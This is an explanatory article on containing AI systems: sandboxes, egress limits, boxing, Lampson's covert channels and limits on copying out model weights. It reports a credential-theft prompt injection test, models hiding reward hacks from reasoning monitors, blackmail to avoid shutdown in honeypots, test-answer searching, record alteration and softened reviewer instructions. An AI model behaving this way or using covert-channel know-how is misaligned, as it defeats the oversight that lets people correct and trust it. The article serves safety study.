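# Containing AI systems: limits on inputs, outputs and environment as a means of control

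## The case for containment and the terms it uses

Containment, in AI safety, means limiting what an AI system can receive, send and reach, whatever the system is inclined to do. It differs from alignment, the effort to make a system inclined to act as its designers or users intend. Researchers first discussed containment for hypothetical machines far more intelligent than people. They proposed the box, which isolates an AI system except for a few chosen channels, the paths by which information passes between the system and the world. Software companies now use containment daily for programs that write and run code on their customers' computers. They usually use a sandbox, a restricted computing environment that limits the files, networks and other programs such a program can use.

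Some engineers who build AI systems would design containment safeguards before alignment ones. The case for this order rests on several separate claims, and stating it exactly requires defining a few terms.

### Models, tools and agents

The AI models discussed here are large language models, programs that take in text and produce text. A model's behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, which training adjusts step by step until the output is useful. On its own, a model affects only the person who reads its output. A tool is a program the model can use, such as a web browser, a file editor or a command line (the window in which a programmer types instructions to a computer). To use a tool, the model writes a request in an agreed format, other software carries out the request, and the result comes back to the model as more text.

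Engineers call that other software the harness. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) uses the word for the software and settings through which a model receives its context, proposes actions, uses tools and has effects outside itself. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, divides an agent into four layers: the model, the harness, the tools and the environment. Anthropic's *trustworthy agents* points out that an attacker can exploit even a well-trained model through a careless choice in any of the other three layers.

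Suppose a developer starts a coding agent in her project's folder and asks it to fix a billing program that crashes whenever an invoice falls on 29 February. The harness passes her request to the model, which responds with a request to read a file. The harness reads the file and returns its contents. The model then proposes a change to one line and requests a run of the program's tests. The tests fail, so the model proposes another change. After twenty or thirty such rounds, the tests pass and the agent reports that it has finished. The model never accesses the disk directly. Programmers can limit what it does because every read, edit and command goes through software that they wrote and can change.

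### What the developer can limit

The inputs of the repair job are the developer's request, the files in the folder, the results of commands and anything the agent looks up on the web. *Agent approvals & security*, OpenAI's manual for its coding agent Codex, describes several ways to limit them. By default, web search uses an index of pages that OpenAI maintains, because live pages expose the agent more to prompt injection, which is text that someone places in an agent's input to make it follow their instructions rather than the user's. OpenAI still tells users to treat the indexed results as untrusted. Elsewhere in the Codex documentation, OpenAI explains that a developer can also make chosen files unreadable, such as one that holds passwords, and still let the agent edit the rest of the project.

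The outputs are whatever the agent changes or sends. By default, Codex can edit files only in its workspace, which consists of the project folder and the computer's directories for temporary files. The project's version history is in a read-only subfolder, which protects the record the developer would need to restore the old program. Commands have no network access, so there is no egress, meaning traffic that leaves a sandbox for another network. If the repair needs the network, the developer can turn on access and, in a separate setting, add a filter that limits it to a list of permitted addresses. Without the filter, commands can reach the whole network.

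The remaining control is over the agent's environment, meaning the machine it runs on and whatever else is there. The environment limits how much harm the agent can do, because an agent's code can access the "files, credentials, and network available to its environment", according to OpenAI's *Sandbox security*. When Codex runs on OpenAI's own servers, the system can use the network and any required passwords during setup to install the libraries that the billing program needs. Before the agent starts work, the system removes those passwords and, unless the developer has chosen otherwise, cuts off network access.

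Codex also has an approval policy, a set of rules on when the agent must stop and ask. Only the technical limits count as containment, since an approval is a way for a person to lift a limit. The protection it gives depends on that person's attention. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approved roughly 93% of its requests, and that the more requests they saw, the less attention they gave each one.

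### Changing what a system tends to do, limiting what it can do

One way to protect the password file is to train the model not to disclose passwords, add a written instruction not to, and have a second model screen what the agent does. Anthropic observes that because models are probabilistic, these measures shape what an agent tends to do but do not change what it can do. The other way is to keep the password out of the sandbox, so that the agent cannot leak it, whatever its reason for trying.

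Anthropic's engineers divide the risk of an agent into the likelihood of a failure and the damage a failure could do. The most harm a system could do with the access it has is what they call its blast radius. Better training has made failures less likely, but the blast radius has grown because people keep giving agents more access. A year before they wrote, the engineers would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, but that level of access is now routine.

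Giving AI agents more access can raise expected harm even when failures become less likely. Alignment aims to reduce *p*, the probability of a failure, while containment aims to limit *D*, the damage a failure does. If expected harm is roughly *p* × *D*, a company that halves *p* but gives its agents enough access to do ten times the damage has made its expected harm five times larger.

### Three sources of danger

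Anthropic distinguishes three sources of danger that a limit has to withstand: a user who misuses the agent, a model that misbehaves, and an outside attacker.

The developer can misuse the agent without malice, for example by telling it to skip a check that annoys her or to run a destructive command she does not understand. A model misbehaves when the agent takes a harmful action that nobody requested. In the repair job, it might delete the failing tests so that the test run passes. Anthropic has seen Claude models search a project's version history for the answers to a coding test. Its engineers say that more capable models make fewer simple mistakes but are better at finding ways around restrictions, including ways that nobody thought to forbid. An outside attacker can plant instructions in a file or web page that the agent will read, or attack the harness in the same way as any other software.

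Real cases do not always fit one category. In February 2026 a researcher at Anthropic, testing the company's defences, emailed an employee a prompt and asked them to run it. The prompt looked like routine instructions, but one step sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs. The danger came from an attacker, but the instruction reached the model through its legitimate user, so neither the model's training nor the screening around it had anything unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment would have stopped the theft: a block on the outgoing traffic and a file system that kept the credentials out of reach.

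Much of containment's appeal is that one limit can work against all three sources. Whether it does depends on who controls the limit. Codex has a setting that removes both the sandbox and the approvals, so neither contains a developer who can switch it on. A limit guards against users only if someone else controls the settings. Anthropic lets a company's administrators decide which folders Anthropic's desktop agent may open.

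### The argument in five premises

The points above, together with some that concern more powerful systems, can be put in order as an argument:

1. Designers shape the behaviour of an AI system only indirectly, and so cannot guarantee it.
2. People can set limits on a system's inputs, outputs and environment directly, and can check them.
3. The limits hold against the system they confine.
4. A system under such limits is still worth having.
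5. Overseers can tell what the system is and which actions are its own.

Conclusion: containment is the realistic safeguard.

Premise 1 is the case against relying on alignment. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes systems like Claude as grown more than built. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) explains his remark by saying that researchers set the conditions for growth but cannot always predict the structure or abilities that result. A programmer can find and correct the line in the billing program that mishandles 29 February, but nobody can fix a model that way when it discloses passwords, because no line makes it do so. The premise has two parts, joined by "and so". One could accept that the shaping is indirect and still think that enough training and testing gives all the assurance anyone needs.

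Premises 2 and 3 are easy to confuse. Premise 2 is about the kind of checking that OpenAI makes possible by supplying commands that run any program inside the Codex sandbox, so that a developer can see what the sandbox blocks. Such a check shows that the limit works on the program she ran, whereas premise 3 is about a program that may look for a way around the limit. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) sets a high standard for containment. It calls for a container in which researchers could safely test artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the range of human abilities. Since the researchers would not yet know how capable the system was, the container would have to stay secure even if the AGI were much more intelligent than they expected. The paper acknowledges that the tests that would show whether testing is safe may themselves be unsafe.

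Premise 4 concerns the drawbacks of containment. Babcock and colleagues sort containment mechanisms by how much they burden the developer. Light ones are about as much trouble as adopting a software library, medium ones noticeably reduce performance or ease of development, and heavy ones severely hinder the system's usefulness. One heavy mechanism is to let the system answer only a small number of multiple-choice questions. This would stop the system from persuading people to release it, but would also make it bad at repairing billing programs. Much milder limits can also hinder the work. An agent without network access, for example, can't fetch a newer version of a library if that is the fix for the 29 February fault.

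Premise 5 is the least obvious. Limits apply to a particular program running under a particular account. To check whether they held, an overseer must be able to tell what that program did. This requires what security engineers call attribution, which means establishing which person, program or agent performed an action. If the coding agent works under the developer's own account, the project's history may show her name on the agent's changes as well as her own. Anthropic treats as open the question of whether an agent has its own identity or acts as an extension of its principal (the person or organisation on whose authority it acts) and inherits that principal's permissions. The records must also be accurate, so Babcock and colleagues require that an AGI have no direct control over its own logs. A programmer who inspects the AGI then sees the computation that actually took place.

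The word "realistic" in the conclusion can be read in two ways. The stronger reading is that containment is enough, and nobody has to solve alignment first. The weaker reading is that engineers should build containment first and add alignment as a further layer. Anthropic's advice to other developers fits the weaker reading, since it recommends designing the limits on the environment first and then steering the model's behaviour within them.

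### Capability control and motivation selection

The best-known treatment of the subject, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), ranks the two in the opposite order. Bostrom asked how a project could keep control of a machine far more intelligent than any human. He set aside the ordinary method of trying a technology out and watching how it behaves, because such a machine could plan strategically and behave well until it no longer had to. That left two classes of method: capability control, which limits what the system can do, and motivation selection, which shapes what it wants to do.

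Capability control, as Bostrom uses the term, is somewhat broader than containment. It includes boxing, stunting (restricting the system's intellectual abilities or its access to information), incentives (giving the system reasons of its own to cooperate) and tripwires (mechanisms that shut the system down at signs of dangerous activity). Containment includes boxing and restricting information, but not incentives or limits on the system's intellectual abilities.

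Bostrom thought physical confinement had several advantages. It is easy to implement, suits many designs, combines with most other methods and is unlikely to cause a disaster that would not have happened anyway. He still described capability control as "at best, a temporary and auxiliary measure". He argued that people will have to master motivation selection unless they plan to keep a superintelligence confined permanently. Confinement also makes the system less useful, and a project that relies on it too heavily may neglect the harder work of motivation selection. Where possible, he would both confine the system and give it motives that keep it from wanting to escape. *Superintelligence 13*, a post written for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, adds that a contained system may be overtaken by an uncontained one built by somebody less careful. The post also says this concern may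 be too pessimistic, since a contained system might help people reach a more stable position first.

Bostrom and Anthropic's engineers disagree less than their rankings suggest, because they have different AI systems in mind. Joe Carlsmith, who writes on the risks of advanced AI, makes this difference explicit in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* (2025). He restates Bostrom's distinction as one between controlling an AI's motivations and controlling its options, which depend on its capabilities and environment. The environment includes oversight as well as fixed barriers. Carlsmith thinks the main difficulty with controlling options is that a sufficiently advanced system might use strategies that people could neither anticipate nor recognise in progress. He therefore expects this kind of control to be most useful with systems that are not yet superintelligent, whose work could help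 people prepare for stronger ones. He thinks people will probably also need a mature science of motivations by the time anyone builds a full superintelligence.

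## Whether designers can shape AI behaviour only indirectly

Premise 1 is that designers shape an AI system's behaviour only indirectly, and so cannot guarantee it. Control is direct when a person writes the rule that produces the behaviour, and indirect when a person chooses the data, rewards and examples from which training produces the rule. As an example of direct control, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in an essay on interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models) that a food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because somebody programmed it to.

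### One step of training

Training repeats a small calculation a very large number of times:

θ ← θ − η∇L

Here θ is the list of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The loss L measures how far the model's output on some examples is from the output the designer wanted. The gradient ∇L gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Each step therefore moves every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss.

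A toy model with two parameters shows how much this leaves undetermined. Suppose the model only has to refuse requests for passwords. It computes a score s = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, where x₁ is 1 if the request contains the word "password" and 0 otherwise, and x₂ is 1 if the request comes from outside the company and 0 otherwise. The model refuses with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and the loss on a request it should refuse is −ln p.

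Every request in the training data happens to have both features. If both parameters start at 0, the probability of refusal, p, is 0.5, and the gradient for each parameter is −(1 − p), or −0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, each parameter rises to 0.05 and p rises to about 0.525. After many steps, both parameters reach 2, and the model refuses 98% of such requests.

Now an outsider asks for "login details" instead. Only x₂ is 1, so the score is 2 and the model refuses just 88% of the time. If θ₁ had started at 1, the same training would have taken the parameters to 2.5 and 1.5, giving a refusal rate of 82%. The designer chose the examples, the loss, the form of the model, the learning rate and when to stop, but nobody chose either refusal rate. The examples did not show which of the two features mattered, so the result depends on the starting point.

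Reinforcement learning uses the same kind of step. A model attempts tasks, and a scoring system rewards the results. The designer chooses what to reward, and training produces behaviour that earns the reward.

The effect of alignment training on real models can also depend on their earlier training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a model specification, a developer's statement of how its model should behave, before giving them alignment training. Two models that went through identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which specification the earlier documents discussed.

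### The argument from emergence

The blogger meanderingmoose (2020), in *Emergence and Control*, argued that people should expect this sort of gap in any intelligent machine. The main example is a river with a rock in it. Someone with only an everyday idea of rivers and rocks would expect the water to flow cleanly around the rock, but whirlpools form behind it. The argument goes roughly as follows:

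1. Intelligence is emergent, meaning that an observer could not predict it from the properties of the parts (neurons, in this case).
2. Creating something emergent takes only the right starting conditions. Anyone can make a whirlpool by putting a rock in a river.
3. Controlling something emergent takes an understanding of how it arises. Even keeping a whirlpool 3 centimetres wide would take a complete model of it, because all parts of its behaviour are interconnected.
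4. People will create machine intelligence by finding a starting structure that works, without understanding what develops from it. The machine's concepts will also keep changing as it learns.

The conclusion is that nobody will be able to write a rule such as "do no harm to humans" into the machine, because nobody will know how it represents harm or humans.

The prediction that people would create AI systems before understanding them has held up well. Anthropic introduces large language models in its interpretability research publication, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, by writing that "nobody really knows how they work internally". The prediction that an AI's concepts would constantly change fits less well, since a language model's parameters usually stay fixed between rounds of training.

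The claim that control requires a complete model is too strong. Someone with a ruler could keep a whirlpool close to 3 centimetres by repeatedly measuring it and shifting the rock. Training controls a neural network in a similar way, by repeatedly measuring the loss and adjusting the network to reduce it. However, this method gives no assurance about conditions nobody has measured, such as a flood. Emergence, as the essay defines it, also depends on the observer. An experienced kayaker expects whirlpools behind rocks, and a better science of neural networks would likewise make their behaviour less surprising. The argument therefore gives a reason to doubt direct control at present, but doesn't show that it is impossible.

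The view that designers can shape AI behaviour only indirectly also does not, by itself, lead to containment. meanderingmoose concludes that people should control intelligent machines as they control one another, through rewards, punishments and something like law. The essay mentions external constraints, such as a barrier in the water behind the rock, but describes them as inexact controls without a complete model of the behaviour. The argument for containment also needs the premise that people can set a limit that rules out the worst outcomes without being able to predict what the system will do within it.

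This is plausible for rivers. A flood wall keeps water out of a town without controlling the width of a whirlpool, and the engineer who builds it needs only an upper bound on the force of the water. If protecting the town is what matters, inexact control of the water inside the wall is acceptable. But an AI system, unlike water, might search for gaps in the limits placed on it. For such a system, the extra premise is only as plausible as the claim that the limits hold against the system they confine.

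In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) calls an input dangerous if it puts an AI in a situation where it could succeed at going rogue. Alignment has to produce motivations that stay safe on dangerous inputs, while containment, if it works, makes fewer inputs dangerous.

### Training that misfires

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, analyses figures from a small training run that was not part of any production model. In that run, a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, the working it writes out before its answer. Reward hacking means earning a reward by a shortcut instead of doing the task, for example by deleting a failing test.

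*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes results in which terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent in its solutions. The share of the model's hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, silent hacks roughly quadrupled while openly discussed ones fell by about a tenth. Anyone monitoring the model by reading its reasoning would have seen an improvement. In a comparable run without access to the model's reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. Dragan and Popa (2026) use the episode in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* to explain why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

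Other researchers take the same precaution. The speaker in *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a reinforcement learning stage that rewards only the model's actions, not its reasoning. Rewarding or penalising the reasoning could teach the model to deceive its grader.

That precaution may not be enough, because other parts of training can also affect the reasoning. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that a model trained with a standard penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour learned to hack while its reasoning described a real attempt at the problem. Learning to hack also led to egregious misbehaviour on some unrelated tests, but not consistently, so a developer could not have reliably predicted whether it would occur.

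Perhaps more often, training has too narrow an effect. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey works on interpretability at Anthropic, the company that trains Claude.

### Training that carries over

Anthropic has also published some of the best evidence that indirect shaping can work. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studies honeypots, fictional situations that offer a model an unethical way to reach its goal. In one, the model can blackmail an engineer to prevent its shutdown. The experiments used older Claude models whose initial training ended before Anthropic published these tests, so that training could not have included descriptions of them.

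The researchers think the original problem was a gap in the training. Nearly all of Claude's safety training at the time consisted of chats without tools. When tested as an agent with tools, Claude tended to fall back on patterns from its initial training, which included science fiction about badly behaved AIs. In one test, Claude misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

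Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs, averaged over three honeypots. Training it on about 10,000 transcripts of an assistant declining very similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. Other training sets used transcripts in which the assistant also reasoned about its ethics and values. The best of these reduced the rate to about 3%, and a set about three times as large reduced it to about 1%.

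In a quite different set of examples, a user faced the ethical dilemma and the assistant only gave advice. Training on three million tokens (pieces of text, usually a word or part of one) of this advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of near copies of the test. The model also did better on a broader automated audit. The quality of the answers mattered a lot. The researchers normally had Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

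Training on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs also helped, reducing the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. In further experiments, the benefits of constitution documents persisted through later reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports much less encouraging results. Documents about misaligned AI made the model behave worse in similar settings, but the effect mostly disappeared after the model learned to reason. On more realistic tests, it made little difference whether the documents showed aligned or misaligned AI. The companies used different documents, models and later training, and nobody has shown which difference matters. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not fully understand why documents work better than chats.

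A model can score well on one test and still behave badly elsewhere. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on near copies of the honeypots, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations unlike those it was trained on, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, the first production model to get the improved training. The speaker in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, another FAR.AI talk, adds that Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on Anthropic's misalignment tests partly because it had become much better at recognising tests.

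Developers seem to do best with failures they can already measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten such failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in longer simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours.

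Progress on one failure does not rule out others that nobody has yet measured. After the progress on blackmail, Anthropic explored a wide range of simulated workplaces and found agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript. Bad habits may generalise too. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes agents that start other agents to review their work and sometimes give these reviewers instructions that make the review less critical. The author tentatively attributes this to a general tendency, learned in training, to play down problems.

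### Steering, editing and hand-written rules

The word "only" in premise 1 is easier to attack, because people can also change a model's behaviour without further training. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. In activation steering, researchers change these numbers while the model is running:

h ← h + αv

Here h is the activations at one layer, v is a direction associated with some concept, and α is the strength of the push. A simple way to find v is to take the average activations over texts that express the concept and subtract the average over texts that do not.

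*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on two small models from Google's Gemma family. Another model graded the answers from 0 to 2 on how clearly they expressed the intended concept, their relevance to the user's request and their fluency. The table gives some results for the smaller model (about 2 billion parameters). The last column gives the share of the overall improvement that remained when the requests were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish instead of English.

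| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Effect kept in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 100% |
| Light fine-tuning (LoRA) | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 92% |
| Learned steering (A-PSR) | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 92% |
| Subtracted averages (DiffMean) | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 46% |

Steering can have a stronger effect than an instruction, but it is less precise. No steering method beat the written instruction on the intended concept in either model without causing more side effects overall. Stronger steering generally caused more side effects. Weak steering sometimes improved scores on unrelated tests, and reversing its direction removed or reversed the gains. This suggests that concepts overlap inside the model, which partly supports meanderingmoose's claim that the parts of a model's behaviour are interconnected. Larger models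 may respond differently.

Persona vectors are steering directions for character traits such as sycophancy, found by the same subtraction of averages. *Persona Vectors* (2025), by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, reports that steering against a trait while the model is running weakens the trait but can also reduce the model's general ability. Steering towards the trait during training did less damage to that ability. The steering supplied the shift towards the trait that the training data would otherwise have produced, so the model itself acquired less of the trait.

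Researchers can also edit a stored fact by changing selected parameters, so that a model gives a new answer. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) reports that editing methods that had scored about 96% in earlier tests succeeded only 38.5% of the time under realistic conditions. Many of those earlier tests had supplied the model with the correct words as it answered. The methods also failed badly after 1,000 successive edits.

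Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes an approach that confines knowledge with both harmful and harmless uses to separate modules during initial training. Developers can then switch each module on or off. This is more direct than steering, but it controls only what the model knows, and the model's other tendencies still depend on training.

None of these methods gives designers fully direct control. A researcher chooses where to intervene and how strongly, but usually calculates the direction of the change from examples. Even a written instruction affects behaviour only through the way the model has been trained to respond to instructions.

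Rules in the harness are the clearest counterexample. A programmer can write a few lines of code that reject any request to edit the folder containing the tests. If the code is correct, it does this whatever the model's reasons. But the rule covers only the actions its author thought of, and a capable model may find another way. Such a rule is also a form of containment, so the most reliable kind of direct control does little to weaken the case for containment. Premise 1 needs only a small correction, to say that designers shape what a model *tends* to do mostly by indirect means.

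### Whether indirect control has to be unreliable

Animal breeding is indirect control with a long record of success. Breeders choose which animals reproduce, without writing any of their genes, and they can predict the average result with the breeder's equation:

R = h²S

S is how far the chosen parents exceed the herd's average. The heritability h² is the share of the variation in a trait that parents pass on predictably. R is the expected gain in the next generation. If the chosen parents weigh 50 kilograms more than the herd's average and the heritability of weight is 0.4, their offspring should exceed that average by about 20 kilograms.

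Breeding has side effects too. Decades of selection for milk yield made dairy cows less fertile, and breeders recovered some of the loss only after they began to select for fertility as well. They had reliable control only over the traits they measured. AI developers face a further difficulty, because an AI system may behave differently when it recognises a test, whereas a cow does not. The equation also predicts averages rather than the behaviour of individual animals, so farmers still keep bulls from placid lines behind fences.

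meanderingmoose takes law as the model for controlling machines, but law and training work differently. The threat of a fine changes what a person stands to gain or lose, whereas a reward in training changes the model itself. Both depend on detection. If a tax office fined only the people who reported their own mistakes, people would report fewer mistakes but would not make fewer. Much the same thing happened in Google's training run. Where one offence could do serious harm, people add physical limits to the law, which is why banks have vaults even though theft is illegal.

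How reliable training needs to be depends on how much harm a failure would do. Suppose testers put a model through 1,000 independent honeypots and it never misbehaves. By a standard rule of thumb, they can be 95% confident that its failure rate in such situations is below about 3 in 1,000. An agent that meets 10,000 of these situations could still fail about 30 times. That may be acceptable if the failure is a mislabelled transcript, but not if it is the theft of a company's credentials. The calculation also relies on two assumptions that Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave reason to doubt: that real situations resemble the tests, and that the model behaves the same way in both.

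Kutasov and colleagues accept this limit and say that Claude Opus 4.5's score of 0% does not guarantee safety in all possible situations. Premise 1 is therefore right that designers cannot guarantee a model's behaviour, but indirect control is only part of the reason. Designers also cannot test every situation that matters, and direct control would not change that. The billing program, for example, crashed on 29 February even though a programmer wrote every line of it.

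## Boxing: isolating a system and limiting what it sends out

A designer can box an AI system without predicting what it will do, but must know every path by which information could leave. Computer scientists faced this problem in the early 1970s, when many people shared one large computer and a customer might run somebody else's program on private data.

### Lampson's confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer who runs someone else's program on private data could stop it from passing the data to the program's owner. A program that calculates income tax, for example, has to read the customer's income, so denying it access would make it useless. Lampson noted that a program that calculates badly leaves evidence in its wrong answers, whereas a leak usually leaves no sign.

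Lampson divided the ways a program can leak data into storage, legitimate and covert channels. Storage channels are files and other records that a tax program, for example, can write and its owner can later read. A legitimate channel is one that the program needs for its work. The owner has to see the customer's bill, so a dishonest program could encode part of the customer's income in the price. A covert channel was not meant for communication but can still carry information. The tax program could vary how heavily it loads a shared computer, and another program running at the same time could detect the change in speed. Lampson observed that a suitable code would get a message through even if the effect were very faint, though perhaps very slowly.

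Total isolation would close all these channels, but a program that can't call on any other program, including the operating system, can do very little. Lampson's more practical rule lets the program call on others if they are also confined or if the customer trusts them. For legitimate and covert channels he proposed masking, in which the customer, rather than the program, determines what goes into them. The customer works out the bill from a published price list. The operating system holds the program to a fixed pattern of activity, if necessary by slowing it down or adding pointless disk reads. If this is too inefficient, a customer who can tolerate a small leak can settle for a limit on how much information the covert channels carry.

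All of this depends on a complete list of channels. Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. When he argued that confinement is possible, he assumed that his six examples covered the full range of channels.

In Lampson's problem, the answer that the tax customer receives is not a leak. AI boxing has an added difficulty, because the person who reads an AI system's answer may also be able to let the system out. The box therefore has to treat the answer as a channel and limit it too.

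### Designs for an AI box

Even a system with a harmless goal may need a box. Babcock and colleagues illustrated this in 2016 with an imaginary AGI trained to get the highest score in the video game Super Mario Brothers. Human players have used bugs in the game to run their own code, which lets them set the score to 2³¹ − 1, the largest number that fits in the space the game reserves for it. A capable AGI might find the same bugs, then look for others in the software that runs the game, in case a higher score was possible. It could end up running its own code on the server while trying only to raise its score.

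The obvious precaution is to isolate the system physically with an air gap, which means running it on a computer with no connection to any network. An air gap is harder to maintain than it sounds, because developers may add a connection to get around a technical problem, and computers give off radio signals that vary with what they are computing. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) adds that an air gap does not protect the test results, the monitoring software or the hardware. An isolated system could still falsify the evidence that researchers would use to decide whether to release it.

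Resetting the system deals with part of this problem. Lampson required a confined program to be memoryless, because a program that remembers a customer's data can give it to its owner the next time the owner calls the program. For an AGI, the 2016 paper calls for researchers to be able to restore the hardware to a pristine state after each test, so the system must never be able to rewrite firmware, the permanent software built into a device. Runs should also be repeatable, so that researchers who see something suspicious can add instruments and observe it again. A reset stops a system from planning across conversations, but the people who talk to it keep their memories, and anything it has persuaded them of may still affect them.

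Bostrom's tripwires, which shut a system down automatically, work only if the system can neither remove them nor inspect them closely. Babcock and colleagues mentioned in 2017 that an alarm might also need to leave out details of what set it off. One reason is that a system able to choose what triggers the alarm could otherwise choose part of what the operators read.

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers suggested building the first human-level systems inside simulated worlds. A system could act freely in its own world but not directly in ours, and researchers could watch it in many different environments before deciding whether to give it more access. In one version, the simulated world has simple laws of physics and the system's thinking runs outside it. A system that examined its simulated body would find no brain there, which would make it harder for it to modify itself. Chalmers expected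 such systems to conclude that mind and body are separate. A detailed simulation would need enormous computing power and might limit how capable the system became, but he thought this could be an advantage because it would give researchers time to study early systems.

Other designs limit what the system may send out. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined an AI that acts only by answering questions, and judged it perhaps safer than an unrestricted AI but still potentially dangerous. In work on confinement published the same year, Roman Yampolskiy focused more on the form of the answers. According to Babcock and colleagues, he classified levels of communication by how much information they let through, and proposed a protocol designed to keep hidden messages out of permitted communication.

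None of these mechanisms is reliable alone. In 2017 Babcock and colleagues checked a public database of software flaws and found that every major product they looked at for sandboxing or virtualisation (running one operating system inside another) had had a critical vulnerability within the previous two years. They therefore recommended combining several dissimilar barriers, so that no single bug would let the system out, and adding software that detects attempts to break through. Even so, they regarded containment as a temporary measure for testing AGIs while researchers developed better safety properties.

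### How much a narrow channel carries

A channel that can send any of *N* distinguishable messages carries log₂ *N* bits per message. A yes-or-no answer therefore carries one bit, and a system that gives one such answer a day sends 365 bits a year. At eight bits per character, that is about 45 characters, or seven to eight English words.

A system may send out more information than its intended answer contains. Suppose it can also choose when to reply, and an observer can tell ten different delays apart. The delay would add log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, to the one bit in the answer. Each reply would then carry about 4.3 bits, and the yearly total would rise from 365 bits to nearly 1,600. More than three quarters of that information would leave through the delay, which is a covert channel.

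Lampson's masking removes this extra capacity. If the operators hold every answer until noon, the delay carries no information. They also have to deal with silence, because "yes", "no" and no reply make three possible messages, or about 1.6 bits. They could record a missing reply as "no".

### Limiting how fast model weights can leave

Such calculations have become useful to AI companies for a different reason. A model's parameters, also called its weights, form a very large file, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's restrictions. A limit on outgoing traffic sets a minimum time for copying the file:

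*t* = *S* / *r*

Copying out a model file of size *S* takes at least *S*/*r*, where *r* is the highest rate at which data can leave. A one-terabyte file takes about 12 days at 1 megabyte per second. At 10 kilobytes per second it takes about 3 years, by which time newer models would probably have overtaken the stolen one. The minimum is the same whether the thief is an outsider or the model itself, as long as the limit covers the total from all the servers and the thief cannot shrink the file much.

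Ryan Greenblatt proposed limits of this kind in 2024, in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it had introduced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" along with its model Claude Opus 4. Its security systems can block unusual traffic that suggests someone is copying the weights. The announcement gives no rate, but Anthropic expects the limits eventually to be low enough that even an attacker who had broken into much of its system would find it very difficult to steal the weights without detection. Introducing the controls also forced the company to list what data was leaving its systems and why, and Lampson thought such lists were very hard to make.

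The limit can't be lower than the traffic that customers need. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) estimates very roughly that OpenAI's models produce a terabyte of text a day and that a leading model is also about a terabyte. A limit just high enough for that traffic would be over a thousand times higher than the 10 kilobytes per second in the three-year example, and would let the whole model out in about a day.

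Compressing the text makes a lower limit possible. In Greenblatt's scheme, the strong model runs in an inner data centre, and a weaker model, whose theft the company could tolerate, runs both there and in an outer one. The weaker model predicts each piece of the answer in turn. Only the information needed to correct its predictions has to cross the boundary, and the outer data centre reconstructs the full text. Rinberg and colleagues tested compression based on language models' predictions. On ordinary chatbot conversations, it would extend the minimum time for a theft from one day to about five, or to about ten if the predicting model was adapted to the subject. For answers to mathematics and programming problems, asking the model to rewrite its answer as briefly as possible would extend the time to about 20 days.

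Rinberg and colleagues' most extreme method, in which a weak model asks a strong one ten yes-or-no questions, would extend it to about 250 days. At its best, this method reduced an answer to 0.06% of its original size. A limit of 10 kilobytes per second allows less than a gigabyte a day, so a company that sends out a terabyte of text a day would have to compress all of it to about 0.09%. The method could therefore reach the three-year figure, but only in the minority of cases where it works best. Rinberg and colleagues say it is not ready for production.

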